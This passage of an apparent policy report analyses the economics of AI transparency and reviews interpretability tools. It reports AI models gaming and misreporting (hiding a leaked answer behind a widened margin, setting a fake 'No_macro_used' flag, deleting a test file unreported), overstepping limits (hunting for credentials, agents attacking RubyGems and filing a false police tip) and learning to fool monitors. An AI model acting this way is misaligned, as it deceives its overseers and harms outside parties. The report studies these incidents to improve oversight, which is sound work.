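When c is 1 and d is 2, each developer does better by being transparent whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. When c is 4 and d is 8, each does better by being opaque, so both end up with 40, although they would get 46 if both were transparent. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both would gain from a rule that required transparency. When c is 20 and d is 30, neither would want the rule, because both would be worse off if they were both transparent than if they were both opaque.

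Different kinds of transparency probably belong in different columns. Keeping graders from seeing a model's chain of thought costs little, so a developer might do it even if its rivals didn't. Turning down a cheaper architecture that reasons without text seems closer to the middle column. Training frontier models with sparse weights, which takes hundreds of times the compute, belongs in the right column. If interpretability earned developers more than it cost, as some mechanistic researchers hope, c would be negative and no developer would need a rule.

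Adding developers makes the dilemma more common. If there were six, and each opaque model did 5 units of harm to every developer, making all six transparent would spare each developer 30 units. That would be more than enough to justify losing 20 units by becoming transparent. But a developer that became transparent alone would spare itself only 5.

Developers' public statements fit the middle case. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, government regulation. The obstacles they list are competition at home and abroad, profit, and opposition from President Trump. Executives who call for a rule without acting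 first may really be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they also risk little by calling for a rule they don't expect to get.

### Harm to people outside the industry

The developers in this example consider only harm to themselves. If each opaque model also does harm e to everyone else, making one model transparent costs c and prevents harm of 2h + e. The d units that one developer loses go to the other, so they don't affect the total.

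In the case on the right of the table, c is 20 and 2h is 10, so society gains from transparency whenever e is more than 10. If e is 15, each transparent model prevents 25 units of harm at a cost of 20. The developers would still prefer to remain opaque, even if they could coordinate, so someone has to represent the outsiders.

A government could make developers pay for the harm their opaque models do. If each had to pay 15, each would get 25 if both stayed opaque and 30 if both became transparent, so both would then welcome a rule requiring transparency. But neither would become transparent alone, because doing so would save 5 + 15 = 20 and cost c + d = 50. The charge would have to be 45, three times the harm to outsiders, before a developer would act alone. A rule that binds both needs no such charge, because neither would fear losing customers to the other.

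In the middle case, a charge of 7 is enough, because 5 + 7 equals the 12 that transparency costs a developer acting alone. A reward of 7 for transparency would have the same effect. A government could provide it by favoring transparent models in its contracts.

### How much business a transparent developer would lose

Nobody has measured d. To measure it, a company would have to sell a transparent model and an opaque one that were otherwise alike, and count the customers who left. The best available evidence comes from models that lag behind their competitors for reasons other than transparency.

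Many customers evidently don't need the most capable model. American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to a report by two US House committee chairs that The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models trailed the best public closed models by about three months. At the growth rates used earlier in this report, that lag corresponds to a compute multiple of about 1.4 to 2.7.

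The adoption of Chinese models suggests that a model can compete despite a three-month lag. But those models are cheap, whereas a transparent model might have the same lag and a higher price, particularly if it took more compute to run, so their adoption is little evidence of how it would fare.

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can pause briefly and still compete. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. The eleven-day halt corresponds to a compute multiple of only 1.04 to 1.13, and OpenAI was still among the leading developers in December. But the company had a security problem to fix, and a permanent disadvantage would be harder to accept than a short interruption.

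OpenAI also spends compute on oversight when no rival is bound to do the same. The Next Web reports that it has accepted a 20% compute overhead for monitoring its own systems. If that means 20% more compute, it is twice the increase that Leike thought might be prohibitive. OpenAI has its own reasons to do this, since its agents have attacked its systems as well as other people's. In the example's terms, h has become large enough to justify some spending even without a rule.

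Some buyers may pay extra for explanations. US law, for instance, entitles rejected loan applicants to specific reasons, so a lender has some use for a model whose decisions it can explain. Guide Labs is trying to sell to companies with similar needs. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a chat platform built on Steerling-8B that lists the concepts behind each passage and lets users suppress them. In the demonstration, the model describes a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral. Plant and Guo suggest that this makes the chatbot more trustworthy for hiring, but a single description is weak evidence for that.

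Clarity launched in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview for partner companies. The launch shows that somebody expects a market for readable models, but it doesn't show that buyers will pay enough to make up for weaker performance. A lender may also decide that a post-hoc explanation of a stronger model satisfies the law, in which case the readable model has no advantage.

### A shared limit on opaque reasoning

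Developers in the middle case need a way to make their choices depend on one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome a Prisoner's Dilemma, while an unconditional one isn't. If one developer promises to be transparent whatever its rival does, the rival gets 53 from opacity and 46 from transparency, so it chooses opacity. If the first developer instead promises to be transparent only as long as its rival is, the rival gets 46 from transparency and 40 from opacity.

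The agreement works only if each developer can find out what the other is doing. Suppose a rival secretly uses an opaque model for a fraction f of the period that the agreement covers, and both are opaque once the first developer finds out. The rival's average payoff is 53f + 40(1 − f), which exceeds the 46 it would get by complying when f is more than 6/13. Inspections therefore don't have to catch cheating immediately, but they have to catch it before about half the period has passed.

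The limit researchers discuss most would keep models reasoning in text. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo write that everyone may benefit from monitorable models, but a developer may abandon them for fear of being outcompeted. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and argue that which of these is needed depends on the "monitorability tax", meaning how much a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. Companies might coordinate voluntarily if the tax is small, but a larger one would require governments to act.

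Nobody will know how much capability developers give up by keeping models transparent until an opaque model outperforms the best models that reason in text. A post about the policy paper *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes an informal survey of technical AI safety people, which asked how much more efficient it would be for models to reason in "neuralese", meaning lists of numbers instead of words. The median guess was tenfold by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability, though answers varied enormously. The post's author suspects that coordination to avoid neuralese would fail if it were more than about three times as efficient.

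These are guesses, but they show how much competitive pressure a limit might have to withstand. If the tenfold gain applied to training compute, developers who kept to text would be 7 to 20 months behind one who didn't, much longer than the three-month lag of the best open-weight models.

A limit could also do harm if it held for a while and then failed. Suppose developers were using their large computing clusters for text-based models when the agreement collapsed. They could switch all that computing power to the more efficient architecture at once and make perhaps a year's progress within a few months. The post leaves open whether this danger outweighs the benefit of a few more years of readable reasoning.

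Before developers can agree on a limit, they need a measure that outsiders can check. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests opaque serial depth. Each company would report the approximate range of depths among its near-frontier models, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It could state each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, giving readers the fixed point of comparison that Pachocki's reference to GPT-4 lacked.

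Redwood Research thinks outside reviewers could check these reports without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to flag false claims. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and disclose roughly how much research computing power and how many researchers they devote to more opaque designs. Including prototypes matters because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

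In *The case for reasoning transparency*, published by Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that the burden of proof should fall on developers. They want developers to commit to transparent architectures, possibly backed by regulation, and to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. This would allow a harmless new architecture that a fixed limit on depth might rule out.

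### Publishing the measurements

Disclosure asks less of developers than a limit does. It can make opacity more expensive by harming a company's reputation, and it can reassure each developer about its rivals. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman updated *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which now proposes five indicators. They chose these from 21 candidates, partly by how informative each one would be and how easily outsiders could verify it. They then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October, with the same result for all three companies:

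| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Disclosure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw chains of thought and relevant architectural details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text matches the model's computation | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitoring system | Partial |
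| Uplift | How much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that companies could feasibly report all five indicators, because each has been reported by at least one company, although four have only been reported in part. The obstacle to full outside access is commercial, since competitors could train their own models on raw chains of thought, and architectural details can leak. Companies have shared some of this material privately. For its pilot risk assessment, for example, METR had access to raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms.

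Even the full disclosures of uplift are hard to compare, because the companies use different tasks and metrics. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to developers, partly to make the indicators harder to game. But a company deciding whether to accept the disadvantages of transparency wants to know whether its rivals are accepting them too, and it can't learn this from scores on different scales. A shared test that outside evaluators ran and changed regularly might be harder to game and still allow comparisons.

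Astra shows that disclosure can do little by itself. OpenAI reported the loss of monitorability, drew much criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure may not be enough. In the middle case, each developer would still prefer opacity if the loss of reputation were worth 3, and the loss would have to be worth 7 to change its choice.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the 2025 position paper, Tomek Korbak says that most interventions involve complex trade-offs, but that developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and deployment decisions seems robustly good. Using the measures is harder than developing them, because a developer has to be willing to reject a more capable model if it scores badly.

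### Liability and legal duties

Liability works like the charge in the example, and its size depends on what a victim can prove. O'Keefe and Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. Their examples from 2026 include OpenAI agents that attacked the software service RubyGems and Anthropic agents that submitted a false tip to a police department. In such cases, written reasoning could help investigators determine whether the act was deliberate or accidental and whether the developer had missed an obvious warning.

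If victims have to prove that a developer was at fault, liability could even reward opacity. Suppose an incident does 15 units of damage, and the victim has an 80% chance of proving fault if the model's reasoning is readable but a 20% chance if it is opaque. The developer then expects to pay 12 units with readable reasoning and 3 with opaque reasoning. A legislature could avoid this by making developers pay regardless of fault, or by letting courts presume fault when a developer can't produce a readable record.

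LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company could comply without storing the chain of thought that led to the incident.

The main federal arrangements are voluntary. In August 2026, leading AI companies met government officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Private rules also do little to reassure rivals, who can't check compliance with terms they haven't seen.

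On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI. A voluntary commitment can solve the middle case if companies can verify it and respond when somebody breaks it, but it can't do much if the companies jointly prefer opacity.

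The European Union asks more of companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They must submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators. It must also include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can judge the results. The Next Web notes that only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops reasoning in text. A developer could therefore supply the samples even for a completely opaque model, and they would help the AI Office judge how the model behaved but not why it behaved that way.

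### Enforcement and foreign rivals

A national rule affects only some competitors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that voluntary restraint is fragile because a developer who holds back while others advance risks elimination. It also argues that sovereignty and the difficulty of verification hinder treaties. It presents these as assessments rather than proof that coordination must fail. The risk also depends on how much transparency costs, which the market evidence helps to estimate.

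If the best Chinese open-weight models are three months behind, an American transparency rule with a compute multiple below about 1.4 would leave American models ahead even at the slowest growth rate used earlier. Above about 2.7, Chinese models built without the rule would overtake them even at the fastest rate. A multiple of ten would put American developers well behind. The objection about foreign rivals is therefore weak against forms of transparency with a low compute multiple and strong against those with a high one. It also assumes that Chinese developers would choose opaque models, which isn't certain. According to *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently put significant effort into making the reasoning of its R1 model more readable.

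A government can protect transparent developers at home by applying a transparency rule to every model sold there, including foreign ones. The House committee chairs have proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure for security reasons. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and the chairs warn that removing those already in use would take years. A domestic rule also wouldn't help American companies win customers in other countries.

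The remaining option is international agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight detailed proposals for such agreements, found many ways to verify and enforce them, including visual and infrared surveillance by satellite. A satellite may reveal a large data centre, but not how many times the model inside loops through its layers, because the same chips can run a model that loops twice or fifty times. Inspectors would need access to the software or interviews of the kind Redwood Research proposes, and employees may not speak freely if their government wants the model kept secret.

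## The optimistic case from mechanistic interpretability

Developers would not need a rule on transparency if researchers could make sense of ordinary models after training. Mechanistic interpretability offers that hope, and the case for it has four steps:

1. Trained networks contain structure that people can understand.
2. Researchers can recover this structure from a finished model, so the model that a company deploys loses no capability.
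3. The tools are improving fast enough to be ready in time.
4. Understanding a model helps its developer build better ones, so competition favours understanding.

The first three steps would be enough to end the conflict between transparency and capability. If the fourth also holds, nobody has to persuade developers to do the work.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah compared a network's weights to a compiled program and thinks people can reverse the compilation, according to Evan Hubinger's interpretation of his views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The recovered code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could read it. Olah thought this was possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so enough work, perhaps inspecting every neuron, should uncover them.

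Olah also drew a curve of how readable models would be as they became more powerful. The simplest are easy to read, because every number in a model like the apartment-price formula has an obvious meaning. Somewhat larger models are confusing. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled versions. With more capacity, the concepts sharpen and models become easier to read until they reach about human level. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people. Hubinger thought models might stay readable past human level if AI systems helped people read them.

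The evidence for the middle of the curve came from image recognition, where InceptionV1 is more powerful than the older AlexNet and easier to interpret. Language models fit the curve less well because superposition mixes concepts within single neurons, and this persists in larger models. The curve could still hold for directions in the activations instead of single neurons. A concept layer like Steerling-8B's works better in larger models, although Guide Labs trained that layer to match its labels.

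Models are now capable enough for the far end of the curve to matter. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student half an hour, without writing anything down. If Olah was right, it may already use some concepts that are unfamiliar to people.

### Finding concepts with a sparse autoencoder

Superposition doesn't rule out the first step of the argument, because a concept can have its own direction without having its own neuron. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on a model's activations while leaving the model alone. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, most of which is zeros. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

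ĥ = b + Dz

D is a dictionary that holds one direction for each entry in z, and b is a constant. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope it corresponds to one concept. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and give the usual training objective. In a simple form, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

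The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

If the earlier network with five concepts and two units has activations of −0.81 and 0.59, a dictionary with the five pentagon directions can describe them exactly as concept C at strength 1, or as B and D together, each at strength 1.62. The penalty is λ for C alone and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours C.

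The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strong a concept is. If λ is 0.2, the lowest total comes from reporting C at 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of features for each input, but then somebody has to choose the number. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 128 known concepts. An autoencoder that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the concepts, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%. With a language model, nobody has a list of the true concepts to check against.

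Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to label them. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most. Finding the rest would take a lot of computing power. If a layer's activations are a list of 8,000 numbers, a dictionary of 30 million features contains 240 billion numbers and a dictionary of a billion features contains 8 trillion. The encoder is usually about the same size, and these figures cover only one layer.

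The features that researchers do find can mislead them. Sometimes several features each represent part of one concept, or a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one. For example, a feature for deception might stay inactive during flattery because a separate flattery feature covers those cases. An auditor therefore can't treat an inactive feature as proof that the concept is absent.

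Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite a comparison between trained models and models with random weights. In several settings, sparse autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on both. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything people can understand.

Simpler tools sometimes work better than sparse autoencoders. In one test of controlling which language a model writes in, a method using the difference between the average activations for different languages scored 84.5, while a similar method using sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, which may account for some of the gap.

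### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how one leads to another. To trace those links, Anthropic researchers trained a component called a cross-layer transcoder, described in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), to imitate the model's neuron layers using features that people can interpret. They substituted it for those layers to create a "replacement model". For a given prompt, software estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draws the result as an attribution graph.

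Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin. A researcher can see that the model identifies Texas before it reaches Austin.

Attribution graphs can also help explain suspicious behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and that this feature outweighed the one for the tool's answer. The model had apparently worked out the answer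 itself and ignored the tool's result.

Each graph covers only one prompt. Even on short, simple prompts, the original method captured a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result. A transcoder also learns to produce the same output as the layers it replaces, but it might compute that output differently. Anthropic's list of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, includes a July 2025 study of how transcoders can be unfaithful in this way.

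Researchers check a proposed circuit by intervening on the original model, but that test can also fail. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers edited a direction made of two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route the model didn't use when left alone. Researchers can also wrongly dismiss a circuit that the model usually relies on, because a backup route may keep the model's behavior normal after they disable it.

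### Turning activations into sentences

An important new tool from Anthropic in 2026, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words instead of using a dictionary of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a list of activations and writes a few paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the list from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description must contain real information if another model can recover the activations from it.

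Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

Always guessing the average activations would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's tools reach 0.6 to 0.8. As with the share of loss recovered, a high score doesn't mean the missing part is unimportant.

Comparing models of different sizes gives mixed evidence on Olah's curve. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions were the most informative on four of five tests. The three autoencoders had different training, so the comparison is rough.

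The descriptions often contain false details. One description, produced from the text of a poem, mentioned a white jacket that was not in the poem. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and so are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. People can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about the model's thinking this way.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model with the hidden objective from the auditing game described earlier. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it. Adding a sparse autoencoder did not help. This is progress on a task where earlier tools had depended on access to the training data, although most attempts still failed. The researchers had revised the grading rules to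 give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, but they settled the rules before grading the final runs.

The verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for every token it examines. At 300 each, covering a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so for now investigators have to choose which tokens to examine.

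### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used most of these tools on early versions of it. Its researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a worrying feature, such as one for deception or unsafe behaviour, was unusually active. Another Claude model sorted the results, and people read the most concerning ones. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored.

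The tools were most useful for judging the intent behind an action. In one incident, a database held the answer to the model's task, and Anthropic had put those records off limits. The model later searched too broadly while fixing an unrelated problem, and the results included the answer. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once it had seen the answer. The model then submitted the leaked figure with a deliberately widened margin of error, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. Its written reasoning already revealed the cover-up, since it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence also suggests that the search itself was probably an accident.

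In another incident, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, and added a line to its code that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations mentioned a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether these apparent thoughts influenced what the model did.

The tools sometimes gave different results. When the model deleted a test file and didn't report it, the verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly mentioned grading, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grading. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include one.

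A feature's label also didn't reliably predict its effect. One feature, which represented unsafe and risky code, was active while the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. When researchers weakened the feature, the model tried ordinary methods instead. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model then noticed the danger and refused, whereas the label alone might have suggested that the behaviour would get worse.

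Anthropic had the most trouble explaining how training had changed the model. The effects of individual features often shifted during training, and the researchers couldn't trace most changes in behaviour to particular features. Searching the training data for telltale phrases sometimes worked better. An auditor who wants to know why a fault arose may therefore learn more from the training data than from the network.

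Finding a fault this way didn't remove it from later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive.

### Amodei's deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei announced Anthropic's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the ultimate aim to an MRI scan that would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. He would "bet strongly" on having this within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he described a race between interpretability and AI capability.

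The tools have advanced quickly. Anthropic's researchers first extracted interpretable features from a one-layer language model in October 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Two years later they were examining the company's most capable model before its release. They are still revising the basic methods. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, describes preliminary work on sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of conversation.

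Reliability has improved much less. Even on the latest reading of "by 2027", Anthropic has only about a year left. An auditor using its new tool without the training data finds a hidden objective that researchers had planted in at most 15% of attempts. In AuditBench, internal tools on average helped only slightly with some models and made results worse with others. In October, METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. Anthropic could still meet its goal if progress speeds up sharply, but no method published so far comes close to detecting most problems.

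Amodei suggested that democracies could gain time by restricting exports of AI chips to China, then use part of their lead to work on interpretability. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether that research succeeds in time. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best public closed models by about three months, so democracies may currently have little lead to use.

### Why Nanda doubts that it will be reliable

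Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. This view is appealing because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its own computation. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, Nanda argued that people who hold this view see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability.

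One of those flaws is that nobody can tell how much a tool has missed. An auditor who wants to show that a model contains no circuit for deception has to decide whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model is enough. In a model with a billion features, 99% leaves ten million unexamined. It isn't practical for people to check every feature either. At one feature a minute during working hours, a person would check about 120,000 a year and need more than 8,000 years to finish. AI systems could do the checking, but they would make mistakes.

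Some of the computation may also have no simple description. Nanda thinks models contain clean, understandable structure alongside a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part. If a model has memorised a million unrelated exceptions, a faithful explanation can't be short, because it would have to list them.

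Models may not represent concepts as separate directions either. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss methods for finding concepts that occupy a curved surface or a space of several dimensions. If a model represented the numbers from 1 to 100 as points along a curve, a sparse autoencoder might divide the curve into twenty features, each active for a few neighbouring numbers. A researcher looking at any one of these features could miss that the model is counting.

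A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Developers could cause this themselves by using the tools in training. Olah proposed using interpretability to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way, but he and his co-authors warned that the model might learn to fool the people inspecting it. OpenAI later saw this happen with text in its experiment with chains of thought. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. That protects the features as evidence but gives up one of the benefits Olah hoped for.

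Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding. A tool that catches half of what other tests miss halves the number of undetected faults, even though nobody would rely on it alone. He sees three main uses:

- Linear probes are cheap enough to run all the time and can decide when to call in a more expensive check.
- Researchers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.
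- Internal evidence can suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which people can then verify by other means.

Anthropic tried the second of these on an early version of Mythos Preview. It found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of the turns examined, though the model's output mostly didn't mention this. Suppressing this awareness increased misbehaviour modestly, mainly because the model helped with misuse more often. The rate of misbehaviour still stayed below that of two earlier Claude models without suppression. This is reassuring about the model, provided that the researchers did suppress its awareness of being tested.

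Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned to more modest aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a network, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which works on measurable tasks related to safety. A pragmatic researcher drops a sophisticated tool if a linear probe works better. This approach makes progress easier to measure, but its value depends on whether success at the chosen task carries over to the danger people care about.

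Nanda is pessimistic with one large exception, which is that he doesn't think he can predict what huge numbers of AI systems working as researchers could do with interpretability. He expects that they may exist before superintelligence does. They could find a new approach, or inspect every feature in detail. If they did the inspecting, developers would need some other reason to trust them.

### Whether understanding pays for itself

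The last step of the optimistic case is that developers will want interpretability for selfish reasons, because it will improve their models. Some alignment researchers say a safety technique has a negative alignment tax when it makes a model more capable or useful. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. It made chatbots less toxic and much better at following instructions, so every leading developer adopted it.

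The example is weaker than it looks because the people rating answers rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together. A developer who rewarded only helpfulness might have built an even more useful model, at least for customers who dislike refusals. A developer also gives up some capability if it spends a million dollars on interpretability research that improves a model slightly, when spending the same sum on extra training would have improved it more.

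Interpretability has at least some commercial value. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The verbaliser's descriptions showed that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. A developer would want to find such an error whether or not it cared about safety.

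Amodei also sees a market for explanations in fields such as mortgage lending, and says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage". He invites competitors who dislike that prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. Fortune (2026) observes that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. This supports the general case for a negative tax, but training can improve a model's behaviour without making the model less opaque.

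If understanding models helps developers improve them, it may also speed up the development of dangerous ones. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted this risk and expected the benefit and the harm to come together. If designing models through understanding works better than trial and error, capability will advance faster, but developers will also be able to anticipate their systems' failures. If it doesn't, interpretability will do little to speed up capability and will still be useful for audits.

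This reasoning leaves out the case where researchers understand enough to build more powerful models but not enough to make them safe. They might use what they learn about one model to narrow the search for a stronger one, which would again be poorly understood. Defenders reply that developers are already making rapid progress with opaque methods, so holding back understanding wouldn't prevent powerful AI.

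Whether interpretability helps on balance depends on how much it speeds up each kind of research. Suppose dangerous models are ten years away and adequate safety methods are twelve. If interpretability makes capability research 10% faster and safety research 50% faster, the dangerous models arrive after 9.1 years and the safety methods after 8. If safety research becomes only 15% faster, its methods arrive after 10.4 years, which is still too late, and everyone has about a year less to prepare. In this example, if capability research becomes 10% faster, safety research must become at least 32% faster for its methods to arrive in time.

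Another danger of mechanistic interpretability, listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is malicious exploitation. Anthropic could make Mythos Preview refuse a risky action by strengthening a feature, so someone with a model's weights could presumably weaken whatever makes it refuse.

The published benefits so far are mostly in diagnosing faults, which suggests that the commercial reward and the acceleration are both still small. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to fund some interpretability research, but not necessarily the kind auditors need. A company gains much more from finding out why its model wrongly answers in Russian, which customers notice, than from searching for a hidden objective that has never affected sales.

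### Partial evidence

The evidence supports limited optimism. Researchers can recover some understandable structure from an ordinary model, including a frontier model before its release, without making it less capable. They can't recover all of it or tell how much is missing. Translating a whole network into readable code remains a research aim, and developers can't rely on it when planning a release.

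Partial evidence is more useful for investigating a model than for showing that it has no faults. When Mythos Preview concealed the leaked answer, Anthropic already knew what to examine and could compare the internal evidence with the model's text and actions. An auditor who finds nothing wrong has no such starting point, and can't rule out a fault that an incomplete tool missed. Developers can reasonably delay a release because of internal evidence, but they need other grounds for going ahead with one.

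Evidence from inside a model will become more valuable if models write down less of their reasoning. The verbaliser's descriptions of the macro incident included a motive that the model's text left out, and overseers will need more evidence of that kind for models like Astra. But Anthropic has relied on models' written reasoning and actions to check its interpretability tools. As the text becomes less informative, researchers will depend more on those tools and have fewer ways to tell when the tools are wrong.
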